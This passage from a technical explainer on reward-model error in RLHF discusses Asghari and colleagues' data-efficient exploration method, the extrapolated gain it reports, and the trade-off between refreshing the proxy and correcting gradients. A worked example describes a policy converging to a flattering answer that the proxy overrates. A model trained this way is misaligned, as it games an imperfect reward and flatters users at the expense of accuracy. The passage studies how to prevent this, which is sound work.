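In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the proxy far more often. For each batch of 64 prompts, their method collects one comparison per prompt and then adjusts both the reward model and the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. To choose each comparison, it generates 16 answers to the prompt, uses 100 small networks to predict which answer in each pair would win, and picks the pair on which the predictions differ most.

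In a test, the method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate of a conventional pipeline that used 200,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, a more than tenfold gain in data efficiency. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, supplied the comparisons.

The paper's thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a two-constant curve to each method's win rates and extended both curves. On the extended curves, a million comparisons with the new method would do as much as a billion with the old one. The training set contained only 200,000 prompts, so the new method's curve extends to about five times the size of the training set, and the old method's to about 5,000 times. Small errors in the fitted constants could greatly change the estimated gain.

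The policy update is a biased gradient estimate, even for the proxy's own reward. It uses the highest- and lowest-rated of the 16 answers and adds a small positive constant to each reward, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge. Because the answers are selected, the constant may not average out as a baseline would, and it can change the direction of the update. In the experiments, performance eventually collapsed without the constant unless the learning rate was lowered, which also reduced performance.

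### Refreshing the proxy or correcting the gradient

New labels can be used to refresh the proxy or to compute the residual correction. Refreshing the proxy reduces its error e on the answers the policy currently gives, which usually reduces the gradient's bias, E[e s]. But some error remains after any finite number of labels, and training then moves the policy towards answers the new proxy overrates, so the bias can grow until the next refresh. The residual correction removes the bias at every step, even if the proxy is never refreshed.

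A refresh can change where training ends even if it leaves some bias in the proxy. If new labels lower the flattering answer's proxy reward from 1.2 to 0.7, the proxy still overrates that answer by 0.5. In the later state of the three-answer example, the gradient for the good answer's parameter is then 0.055 instead of the true 0.134, but it has the right sign, and the policy will converge to the good answer. If the refresh lowers the proxy reward only to 1.1, the policy still converges to the flattering answer.

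Correcting gradients and refreshing the proxy also use labels differently. In one of their cheapest settings, Ye and Benton bought 3,000 reviews at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps. Spread evenly, 1,500 labels would give three per update, which is far too few to correct any single gradient precisely, although the noise partly averages out over many updates. A refreshed proxy applies what it learned from those labels to every answer until the next refresh, including answers the expert never saw. This generalisation gets more use out of each label, but it also introduces new errors.

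Neither Ye and Benton nor Asghari and colleagues compare refreshing the proxy with correcting the gradient using the same number of labels. A developer can use the same labels for both, provided they use each batch to correct the gradient before training the proxy on it. Refreshing the proxy then makes later residuals smaller, which reduces the noise in the correction, and the correction removes the bias that remains.
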